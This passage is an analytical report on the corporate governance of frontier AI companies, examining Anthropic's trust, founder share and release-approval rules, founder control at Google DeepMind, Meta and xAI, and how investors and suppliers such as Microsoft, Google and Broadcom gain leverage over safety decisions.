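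If all the founders gave away the 80% of their stock that they have pledged, they would together own about 2% of Anthropic but still control the general vote, because selling or issuing other shares doesn't reduce the 50.1%. Giving the stock away might make them better guardians of the mission, because they would lose less money if a safety delay hurt the share price. But each would still have about $4 billion of shares at the offering price of $83, so they would hardly be disinterested.

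Donors can keep the voting rights to stock they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. This arrangement makes little difference while the Class F share exists, but it could matter later.

A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose shareholders propose an annual outside safety audit, and Class A holders favour it by 70 to 30. The proposal passes if the founders are deadlocked, because the Class F votes also split 70 to 30, but it fails if four of the seven founders oppose it.

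*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the founders' 50.1% of shareholder votes can't be added to or compared with the Trust's four of seven board seats, because the two numbers measure votes on different things. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the charter. A full set of Trust-chosen directors could therefore stop the founders from selling the company or giving up its public benefit status, and the founders could stop the directors from doing either.

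### How secure is four out of seven?

The listing also gave the founders more power over the board. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, while holders of voting preferred stock, which investors typically buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders choose all three directors.

The Trust elects the other four directors, but it can't fill all four seats alone. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a member of an OECD expert group on AI risk mentions "additional approval requirements" for one of them but doesn't say who must approve. If it is the founders or the directors they elect, the Trust can freely choose only three directors, the same number as the founders. Requiring both sides to accept the director who decides close votes might be a sensible compromise, but it would mean that the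 Trust can't control the board on its own.

Even on the more generous reading, the Trust has a majority of only one vote. The table assumes that directors side with whoever elected them, but real directors often won't.

| Trust's directors | Founders' directors | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The Trust's directors win |
| 3 | 3, with a chief executive's tie-break | The founders' directors win |
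| 3 | 3, without a tie-break | The proposal fails |
| 2 | 3 | The founders' directors win |

Under the charter loops described in October, Dario Amodei could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Anthropic replaced that charter at the listing. If the new charter keeps the rule, a single resignation turns a Trust majority into a founder majority. If it doesn't, the ordinary Delaware rule applies, and a proposal needs the votes of more than half of the directors present.

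A tied vote with no tie-break favours whoever wants no action, because the motion fails. If the directors tie on ordering a halt to a release, the release goes ahead, but if they tie on giving an approval that the company's policy requires, the release has to wait. Amodei would have a conflict of interest in a vote on his own job and so couldn't break a tie, but he wouldn't need to, because a tied vote to dismiss him would fail.

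With all four seats filled, the Trust's directors could quickly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. He would probably stay on the board, since the founders elect his seat. He and his co-founders would still hold the Class F share and could then ask the employees for help.

### Was the Trust "powerless"?

In 2024 critics began to argue that the Trust might be powerless, because Anthropic hadn't said how large a majority of shareholders could override the trustees, or whose shares counted. If a handful of investors could form that majority, the trustees could do only what those investors tolerated. The critics couldn't show that a handful of investors had this power, but they could show that Anthropic was citing the Trust as evidence of its commitment to safety while withholding the document people needed to judge whether it worked.

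Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until the last moment. Its terms were still undisclosed on October 22, four days before the filing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Bilanz, although Anthropic had already been presenting itself to stock-market investors. Outsiders had to rely on the charter. Earlier that month, loops noticed that the charter allowed the Trust's share to become an ordinary share only if the Trust consented and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. The override that Anthropic had described didn't require the Trust's consent, so it had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also mentioned a private Voting Agreement that might have bound the Trust to choose particular directors.

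Accounts differ on whether the Trust could block decisions directly. Bilanz says it can, but loops found a narrower right in the charter, which required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This was presumably so that the trustees could ask their directors to intervene. Notice is useful only if those directors have enough votes to act, which they didn't from May until at least October.

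The new share classes address part of the criticism. Amazon and Google were the obvious candidates to override the trustees, and neither has a general vote, so an override led by the big technology investors now looks unlikely. But if Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and employees can still take away the trustees' power by acting together. His wording implies that the founders can't do it alone, and the employees have their own Class E votes on certain protections.

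Stokel-Walker calls changes to the structure "wickedly tricky" because several parties have to agree. That is true when the parties want different things, but change is much easier for two groups that already agree, as founders and staff are likely to in a fight over the chief executive.

OpenAI's employees had no votes in November 2023, so they had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees could support a dismissed chief executive by voting, without giving anything up. Requiring a larger majority of employees wouldn't help the trustees much in a revolt as large as OpenAI's, where 91% of staff signed the letter backing Altman.

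The employees' vote could also protect the Trust. If the founders abandoned a safety commitment and the trustees objected, researchers who joined Anthropic because of that commitment could refuse to help remove the trustees. A founder would then need to persuade much of the staff, which is harder than persuading six colleagues. The override is most dangerous to trustees who act against popular founders without first convincing the staff, as OpenAI's directors did.

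### Who can take the trustees to court

The trust agreement also determines who can sue if the trustees neglect their purpose. According to Sharma, the voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each do so. Outside shareholders, alone or as a group, can sue only if they have at least 10% of the voting power, not counting the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. They must have held that voting power continuously for at least a year and must keep it until the lawsuit ends.

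Hardly anyone could meet that test. Those exclusions leave essentially the Class A stock. At the offering price, about two-thirds of Anthropic's shares would be worth near $1 trillion, so a group would need roughly $100 billion of stock. Nobody who first bought in the November offering can qualify before November 2027. Amazon's and Google's shares presumably don't count toward the test, because they carry no votes.

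For comparison, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance its interests. Sharma adds that the 10% rule restricts only the enforcement of the trust, so smaller investors keep their other legal remedies. But those remedies concern the directors' conduct or what Anthropic tells investors, and don't give a small shareholder a way to make a passive trustee act.

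A high threshold has a reasonable purpose, since it stops a speculator from buying a few shares and suing trustees who delayed a product. But only the trustees themselves, the company and its founders can easily sue, and the founders would have no reason to complain if the trustees became too deferential to them. The Trust is also not a charity, so unlike OpenAI's Foundation, it has no attorney general to act for the public.

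### Who decides whether to release a model

Trustees don't normally make decisions about particular models. According to Anthropic's filing, cited by Popular AI, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice. The directors supervise the executives, who run the company.

Before each release, a group called the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. Based on the results, Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict who can use the model or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, helps oversee the process.

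Sharma reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the "ultimate determination" in most cases to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy. They decide whether the assessment in the company's Risk Report is adequate and whether the plan to develop or release the model is acceptable.

An important exception applies when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' models pose anyway. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

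Suppose testers find that a model could help an amateur build a dangerous pathogen, and that the planned safeguards stop most attempts but not all. If Amodei concludes that the remaining risk is low, he and the officer can approve the release themselves. But he would need the approval of the directors and the trustees if he conceded that the risk is substantial and argued that holding back would protect nobody because a rival already sells an equally capable model.

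The exception is well chosen, because "somebody else will do it anyway" is the argument that competing companies find hardest to resist. But the same model could take either route, depending on how executives describe its risks. The people writing the report have a reason to be optimistic, because a frank report brings in two more bodies that might say no. Anthropic could remove this incentive by letting the trustees or an outside evaluator decide which route a model must take.

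The trustees' approval right is also less secure than their right to elect directors, because it is in a policy that Anthropic writes and has revised before, rather than in the charter. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, but they have a formal say in fewer decisions than the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

Because Anthropic's board has a vacancy, its directors could split three to three over a Risk Report. If Amodei can break ties and the directors don't treat his role as a conflict of interest, he could cast the deciding vote to approve his own plan, leaving the Trust as the only remaining check.

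### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

Sharma argues that authority to pause is worth little unless the company can pay for a pause, and he suggests that finance chiefs work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic's contractual commitments for the year from September 30, 2026 total about $70.7 billion, or about $17 billion per 90 days. Nearly all of its longer-term commitments are for computing. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales after fees.

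So Anthropic could pay those bills several times over during a 90-day delay, and its existing models would keep bringing in money. At least for the first year after the listing, the company would struggle to justify skipping a safeguard by citing a need for cash. A long delay, or several in a row, would be harder to afford, because Anthropic orders computing capacity well before it needs it and has committed roughly $900 billion over a much longer period.

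Sharma also wants consequences for executives who bypass a safeguard, and Anthropic's arrangements are weaker on this point. The board can discipline or dismiss such executives, but to act against Amodei, the directors would again need four votes, and founders and staff would have to tolerate the decision.

### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic defends the founders' share as a way to protect the mission from market pressure. It works well against that particular threat, since shareholders angry about a delayed model can't replace any directors.

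Investors are used to such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that investors accept fewer votes in the companies they most want to own, and returns don't measure whether founders keep their promises.

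The defence also assumes that the pressure to cut corners comes from outside. But founders can be overconfident, and they may believe that their model is safer than whatever a rival would release. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it can't. If that plan is too dangerous, the founders' own judgement needs checking, and shielding them from shareholders makes the problem worse.

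The Trust is supposed to act as a check on Anthropic, but none of its four members in October was a specialist in AI safety. Mowshowitz describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

Most of the Trust's work depends little on research experience in AI. Trustees don't need it to choose a competent director or notice that a chief executive is being evasive. Bernanke's years at the Federal Reserve are relevant to these tasks, and Stubbs has experience giving the government technical advice. Narasimhan, whom the trustees appointed to the board, leads a company that can't sell a drug until regulators have examined the trials.

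To approve a Risk Report, the trustees would have to judge how much danger a new model adds when several others already exist, and the people best able to explain the evidence would work for Anthropic. Appointing an AI safety researcher to the vacant trustee seat would help, as would technical advisers whom the trustees could hire without the company's permission.

The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who calls reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. This objection is weaker now than in 2023, because Shah is the only original trustee left and the trustees elected the other three. Daniela Amodei's advance notice of new candidates now seems a more serious problem than who chose the first trustees,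 because it will affect every future appointment.

These arrangements make Anthropic's mission very hard for outside investors to overturn. They do much less to restrain the founders, who elect three directors, lead the company and can overrule the trustees if the staff support them. People who trust the founders can reasonably regard this as the best available protection, but those who don't have less reassurance, because the Trust is in a weak position to use its legal power against the founders.

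### After the founders

The balance would change if the founders left. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have, for 90 days, belonged to the company that holds it, but the Trust's share has no expiry date. Class A holders would then elect the three general seats, and the Trust would keep its four. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic after that.

Anthropic has planned staggered board terms as an extra defence for this period. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, so that only about a third of the seats would come up for election in any year. A bidder normally needs two annual elections to take over such a board. But no bidder could win a majority while the Trust elected four directors, so the staggered terms would matter most if the Trust had also lost its share. Anthropic has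 also provided for that share to pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the people electing most of the board might by then have little interest in enforcing them.

The trustees would therefore gain the most power after the founders they might need to restrain had left. All seven founders belonged to the company that held the Class F share when Anthropic listed, so five would have to leave first.

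## Founder and parent-company control at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no separate body, such as a foundation or trust, to protect a mission. Comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic may help show what such a body adds. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at the parent companies of the other two labs, so outside shareholders can't overrule them. DeepMind's founders once tried to secure independent oversight, and xAI began with a legal duty to the public, but neither arrangement lasted.

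### DeepMind's attempts to win independence

DeepMind's founders negotiated over who would control any future AGI before they sold their London company to Google in 2014. 9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine 1843, reports that the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

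On paper, this was a stronger power than that of Anthropic's trustees, who mostly have to act through the directors they appoint. But the account of its legal force came from one anonymous source, and outsiders didn't know who sat on the board. All three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be members. If so, the board was partly a way for them to keep control of what they had sold.

The contract evidently didn't satisfy DeepMind's managers, who then spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure. The options included a partial spin-off and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). The managers reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful AI, while Google thought independence made little sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff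 that Google had ended the talks, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders had the most leverage before they sold the company to Google, when they could still refuse. Afterwards, Google owned and funded it. The founders could have threatened to leave and take researchers with them, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, stayed.

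DeepMind's medical arm also had an Independent Review Panel. The Wire's review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists the panel among a series of failed governance experiments.

### Who decides at Google DeepMind now

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. Hassabis, whose company had sought independent oversight, led Google's AI work for the next three years. He was an influential advocate for caution, but that protection depended on his keeping the job.

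Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took over daily operations and the development of Google's Gemini models. He does not have the title of chief executive. Google was under commercial pressure at the time, with its next flagship model months late and several senior researchers leaving for rivals.

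A dispute over releasing a Gemini model could therefore go from Kavukcuoglu to Pichai and then to Alphabet's board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of Alphabet's votes, could replace the directors. This reporting line shows who could overrule a release decision, but not who normally approves one. Nobody in that line has a legal duty to put safety ahead of the interests of Alphabet's shareholders.

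Google also decided that summer to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose independence, access and some of its ability to detect threats. The loss of access seems the more serious worry, because people outside DeepMind may learn about a model later than the people building it. The move could increase or reduce the team's independence, since the team will no longer belong to the unit whose models it examines, but its new department has its own reasons to protect Google's reputation.

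### What shareholders can do at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but casts most of its votes. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), he holds 99.8% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one. In April 2026 this gave him 60.8% of the total vote.

Shareholders can still put proposals on the ballot at Meta's annual meeting, but all ten put to a vote in May 2026 failed, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Two concerned AI. One was for a yearly report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to develop AI, and the other was for a data protection assessment of Meta's chatbots.

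The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* recalculated the votes without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he had voted them all against the proposals. This assumption is safe because he holds more than twice as many votes as any proposal received.

| Proposal | Support among all votes | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Report on AI data risks | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
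| Publish voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal for equal voting rights at Meta, which other shareholders overwhelmingly supported. But the two proposals asking for more information about Meta's AI would have failed even without his votes, because most other shareholders didn't vote for them.

These votes are an imperfect test of how shareholders would respond to a dangerous model. Both AI proposals were mainly about data, and neither asked Meta to delay anything. Some investors may also have accepted the board's reply that Meta already reviews these risks internally and that a committee of directors oversees its use of data.

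Even a successful proposal of this kind only makes a request. Its main use is to make the board defend its position in public and to show how much support critics have. On AI data, that support has hardly grown. An earlier version of the same proposal received 9.93%, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*

Meta's board argues that it provides independent oversight despite Zuckerberg's votes. Every director except Zuckerberg counts as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the board describes its lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, as a counterbalance to him. The directors can question Zuckerberg and could even dismiss him as chief executive. But as Meta's largest shareholder, he could then vote them out, so they still depend on him for their seats even though they are independent of management.

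Zuckerberg can also keep directors whom other shareholders reject. Without his votes, director John Elkann would have received 44.6% support. Elkann missed more board and committee meetings than most of his colleagues.

### How xAI gave up its public duty

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a legal form similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was general and not specific to AI: to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an annual outside assessment of xAI's compliance and a public report on its impact.

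xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The change went largely unnoticed. A year later, an Associated Press article by O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation, and so did Musk's own lawyer in a court filing. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, eventually found the change in xAI's corporate filings.

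Experts noted that xAI had never published the impact reports expected of a benefit corporation. Dropping that status may therefore have changed little in practice, but it showed that a company can claim a public purpose at launch and abandon it within about a year, with no outside body able to object.

Musk then combined xAI with two of his other businesses. xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The second deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026), so xAI made up about a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as transactions between companies under common control, which means Musk was in effect on both sides of each.

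Before SpaceX listed, Musk held 12.3% of its Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Together they gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board on their own, so Musk could lose his majority in the general vote and still choose most of the directors. Anthropic's Trust also elects directors through a special class of shares, but at SpaceX the chief executive controls that class.

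SpaceX goes further than Meta in protecting its founder. Investors who objected to the structure before the listing pointed out that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director. They concluded that he can be fired only if he votes against himself, Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX's directors lack the legal power that OpenAI's directors used to dismiss Altman in 2023, though OpenAI's directors couldn't keep him out.

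SpaceX's charter also lets Musk run competing businesses, according to Fortune (2026). If SpaceX's directors objected to an xAI project, he might be able to pursue something similar at another of his companies.

### The argument over founder control

Meta's board says unequal voting rights let it and the company's managers "focus on the long term". This is a serious argument for anyone who wants AI companies to slow down when a model looks dangerous. A chief executive who delays a model by six months may have to report two disappointing quarters, while the benefit may be an avoided accident, which nobody can measure. Ordinary shareholders might replace the board over those results, but Zuckerberg or Musk could accept them and keep his job.

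But founders can use the same freedom to speed up. Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025 as investors worried about its AI spending, according to the shareholders who proposed equal votes. Those investors were worried about money rather than safety, but they might have slowed Meta's AI work if they had controlled the company. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69 billion. Musk can keep spending at that rate for as long as he can raise the money, even if other shareholders object.

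Founder control doesn't remove financial motives either. Zuckerberg and Musk own large stakes and lose billions when their companies' shares fall. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving Alphabet to co-found a public benefit corporation. According to Nolan, he said that being outside a public company would leave his team freer to make choices that weren't purely in its financial interests. Page and Brin's votes already protected Alphabet from being outvoted by other investors, so Dean apparently thought that wasn't enough. (Alphabet is a founding investor in his new company and will supply its computing power.)

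Critics object that founder control removes the last people who could overrule the chief executive. The votes on Meta's AI proposals suggest that outside shareholders wouldn't often do so for the public's sake. They might, though, after an accident that lost them money and made the danger obvious. At an ordinary company they could then replace the leadership, but at Meta or SpaceX they would have to persuade the founder to go. This difference matters most after an accident serious enough to reveal bad leadership but not so serious that replacing the leaders would be too late.

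According to Jay Ritter's figures, reported by Lichtenberg, 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders who want this much control are therefore asking investors for something that has become fairly normal.

Ritter found higher three-year returns at technology companies with unequal votes, which fits the Meta board's claim that such structures need not hurt performance. But these returns don't show whether founders are careful with dangerous technology, because share prices measure what investors gain, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. A company that skipped its safety tests and was lucky for three years would raise the average. An average over several decades of technology companies also cannot show how often a founder nobody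 can overrule makes a rare but disastrous mistake.

### What guardians add

The five companies differ in who could legally stop a chief executive from releasing a model that the company's testers judged too dangerous.

| Company | Who could intervene | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board | Page and Brin can replace the directors, who have no separate duty to a safety mission |
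| Meta | Meta's board | Zuckerberg can vote the directors out |
| xAI | SpaceX's board could object | Musk elects most directors, and only Class B votes can remove him |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee | They depend on the company's staff, who may side with the chief executive |
| Anthropic | The board, if the Trust's directors have a majority | The founders hold the Class F share and, with employees' support, can override the Trust |

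OpenAI and Anthropic give people other than founders and investors a legal role in stopping a model release. At Alphabet, Meta and xAI, directors who wanted to stop one would need the founders to support or at least tolerate the decision. Alphabet's founders no longer run the company, so they might side with the board against Pichai. Zuckerberg and Musk run Meta and xAI, so they would have to accept being overruled by their own boards.

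The difference in legal power is real, but it is much harder to show that it changes how companies behave. Five companies are too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ in many other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of concern about safety, which probably influenced whom they hired and which structures they chose. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on investors. If Anthropic kept a costly promise that xAI broke, the reason could be Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the founders' beliefs, the staff or what customers wanted.

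Comparing one company before and after a change in its structure would avoid some of these problems. xAI's loss of benefit status is a poor test, because the company hadn't published impact reports even while it had the status. The change at Google DeepMind in August 2026 is more promising, since the same company now develops Gemini under a different leader. But the company was behind schedule and losing researchers when Hassabis stepped aside, so if it becomes less cautious, either competition or the new reporting line could be the cause.

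## How investors and suppliers can influence safety decisions

Outside investors can't choose most of the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic, and founders can outvote them at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. But funders can have influence without votes, because a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars and rent most of its computers depends on whoever provides the money and the computers. Several of the biggest providers are strategic investors, meaning they are also the company's suppliers, customers or competitors.

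Critics often conflate three claims about funders: that they have leverage over an AI company, that they have used it, and that using it changed a safety decision. A contract can be enough to show leverage. Showing that a funder used it requires evidence of a demand or a threat. Showing that it changed a safety decision also requires knowing what the company would have done otherwise.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

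Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. On paper, this gave the directors strong leverage over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, because they could keep the most powerful systems out of its products. But it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Because this definition is based on profit, it doesn't measure how dangerous a system is.

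According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Microsoft had the power to block OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalisation and approved it in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

| | Before the recapitalisation | Terms agreed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | A capped share of profits | About 27% of the ordinary shares |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, but an independent expert panel must verify it |
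| Microsoft's licence to the models | Ended at AGI | Lasts until 2032, including models built after AGI |
| OpenAI's computing | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal, but OpenAI must buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |

The deal is good evidence that Microsoft used its leverage. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and its directors lost their power to cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI. But OpenAI also benefited, notably by gaining the freedom to buy computing elsewhere.

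The new terms settle who can use OpenAI's technology, not whether a particular model is safe to release, though the two questions can overlap. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI are subject to safety guardrails, and it is unclear how far the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could control Microsoft's use of a model it already has.

### Funding that depended on restructuring

Other investors set deadlines for OpenAI to restructure. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if it didn't do so within two years. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but could halve that amount if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. By Obsolete's count, OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion. Once the restructuring was going ahead, SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment.

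OpenAI told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had "declined to invest" because of its nonprofit governance, but it was asking for permission to restructure and so had a reason to exaggerate. Luigi Zingales, one of the economists who coined "amoral drift", argued that capping returns at 100 times an investor's money hardly limits fundraising, and that OpenAI's real aim was to escape its mission. His argument is strongest for the earliest investors, because OpenAI had planned lower caps for later ones.

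These conditions are the clearest case of funders using money to change how an AI company governs itself. The investors got the profit caps removed, but the nonprofit kept its right to appoint directors, so the conditions changed who profits from OpenAI more than who decides whether a model is safe. Removing the caps may still affect safety indirectly, because investors now gain from any further growth.

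Directors can also have ties to a lab's commercial partners. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups on OpenAI directors Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, each of whom ran a business that was an OpenAI customer or could benefit from its growth. California requires a majority of OpenAI's directors to be independent, but lets the board decide who qualifies. These ties are potential conflicts of interest, but they don't show that any of the three put another business ahead of safety.

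### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to demand information about these partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that Microsoft, in its deal with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, in their deals with Anthropic, had received shares of revenue or equity and some rights to be consulted. The staff also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

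The FTC's staff worried that the deals could make it expensive for AI companies to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information. These were concerns about competition. The staff's report did not examine whether a partner had influenced a safety decision, and it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC changed leadership three days after publishing the report. Its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from part of it. In March 2025 Britain's competition regulator closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, concluding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Both regulators had relied on contracts that the public couldn't read. Because Anthropic wanted to sell shares, it published versions of several of its own contracts in October 2026.

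### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's spending commitments had reached $895.4 billion when it amended its prospectus on November 2, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The table of its main suppliers draws on three accounts of the filings: *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

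| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Main source of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Can defer some funding if revenue falls short |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Releases further funding as computing capacity grows |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | Sells Claude to its own cloud customers |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Finances part of the rent |
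| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic generally has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreed minimums for computing "regardless of actual usage". It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it, although it can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which also develops competing models, has the most direct means of pressuring Anthropic because it will soon be able to cancel their contract without any breach. Anthropic would then have three months to replace the capacity, for which it expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month by December 2026. But Anthropic can cancel on the same terms, so the contract is also its easiest large expense to cut during a long delay.

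The cloud companies are also important sales channels. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Customers who buy Claude through Amazon could probably buy it directly, but many companies prefer to stay with a supplier they already use.

### Money that arrives only if Anthropic grows

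The funding condition most relevant to safety is Google's right to defer money linked to a revenue target if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months is below that target. Google could tie as much as $30 billion to these targets, according to Rijo. It bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement, and Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, but it redacted them from the published contract.

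A revenue target can influence a release even if no one at Google asks for anything. An executive deciding whether to delay a model would know that a weak quarter might hold up billions of dollars in funding. Funders may therefore have had influence even if they made no threats.

Amazon's agreement provides up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Slowing the whole expansion of computing might affect these milestones, though holding back one finished model wouldn't obviously do so.

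Amazon's agreement also caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, and Google's caps its stake at 14.99%. Zinner reports that each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps give Anthropic little protection. Amazon held 14.6% after the listing, so it presumably waived its cap, unless the contract calculates the percentage differently.

Broadcom's arrangement is the most unusual. It has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for chips. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds it to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the debt outstanding for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.9 billion at 13%.

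Anthropic warned investors that some defaults could make much of the lease payable at once and limit its use of the $42 billion, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic also acknowledged that Broadcom's roles as lender and chip supplier create "potential conflicts of interest". But delaying a model isn't itself a default, and Broadcom would gain this leverage only if Anthropic missed payments or broke other terms.

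Banks and the investment firm Blackstone have arranged another $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips for lease to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) states that the company supports the future value of the chips for part of that debt. Lenders want regular payments and, unlike shareholders, don't share in spectacular growth. They might therefore accept a short delay that made a ruinous accident less likely, as long as the lease payments continued.

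### Suppliers who bought shares at the listing

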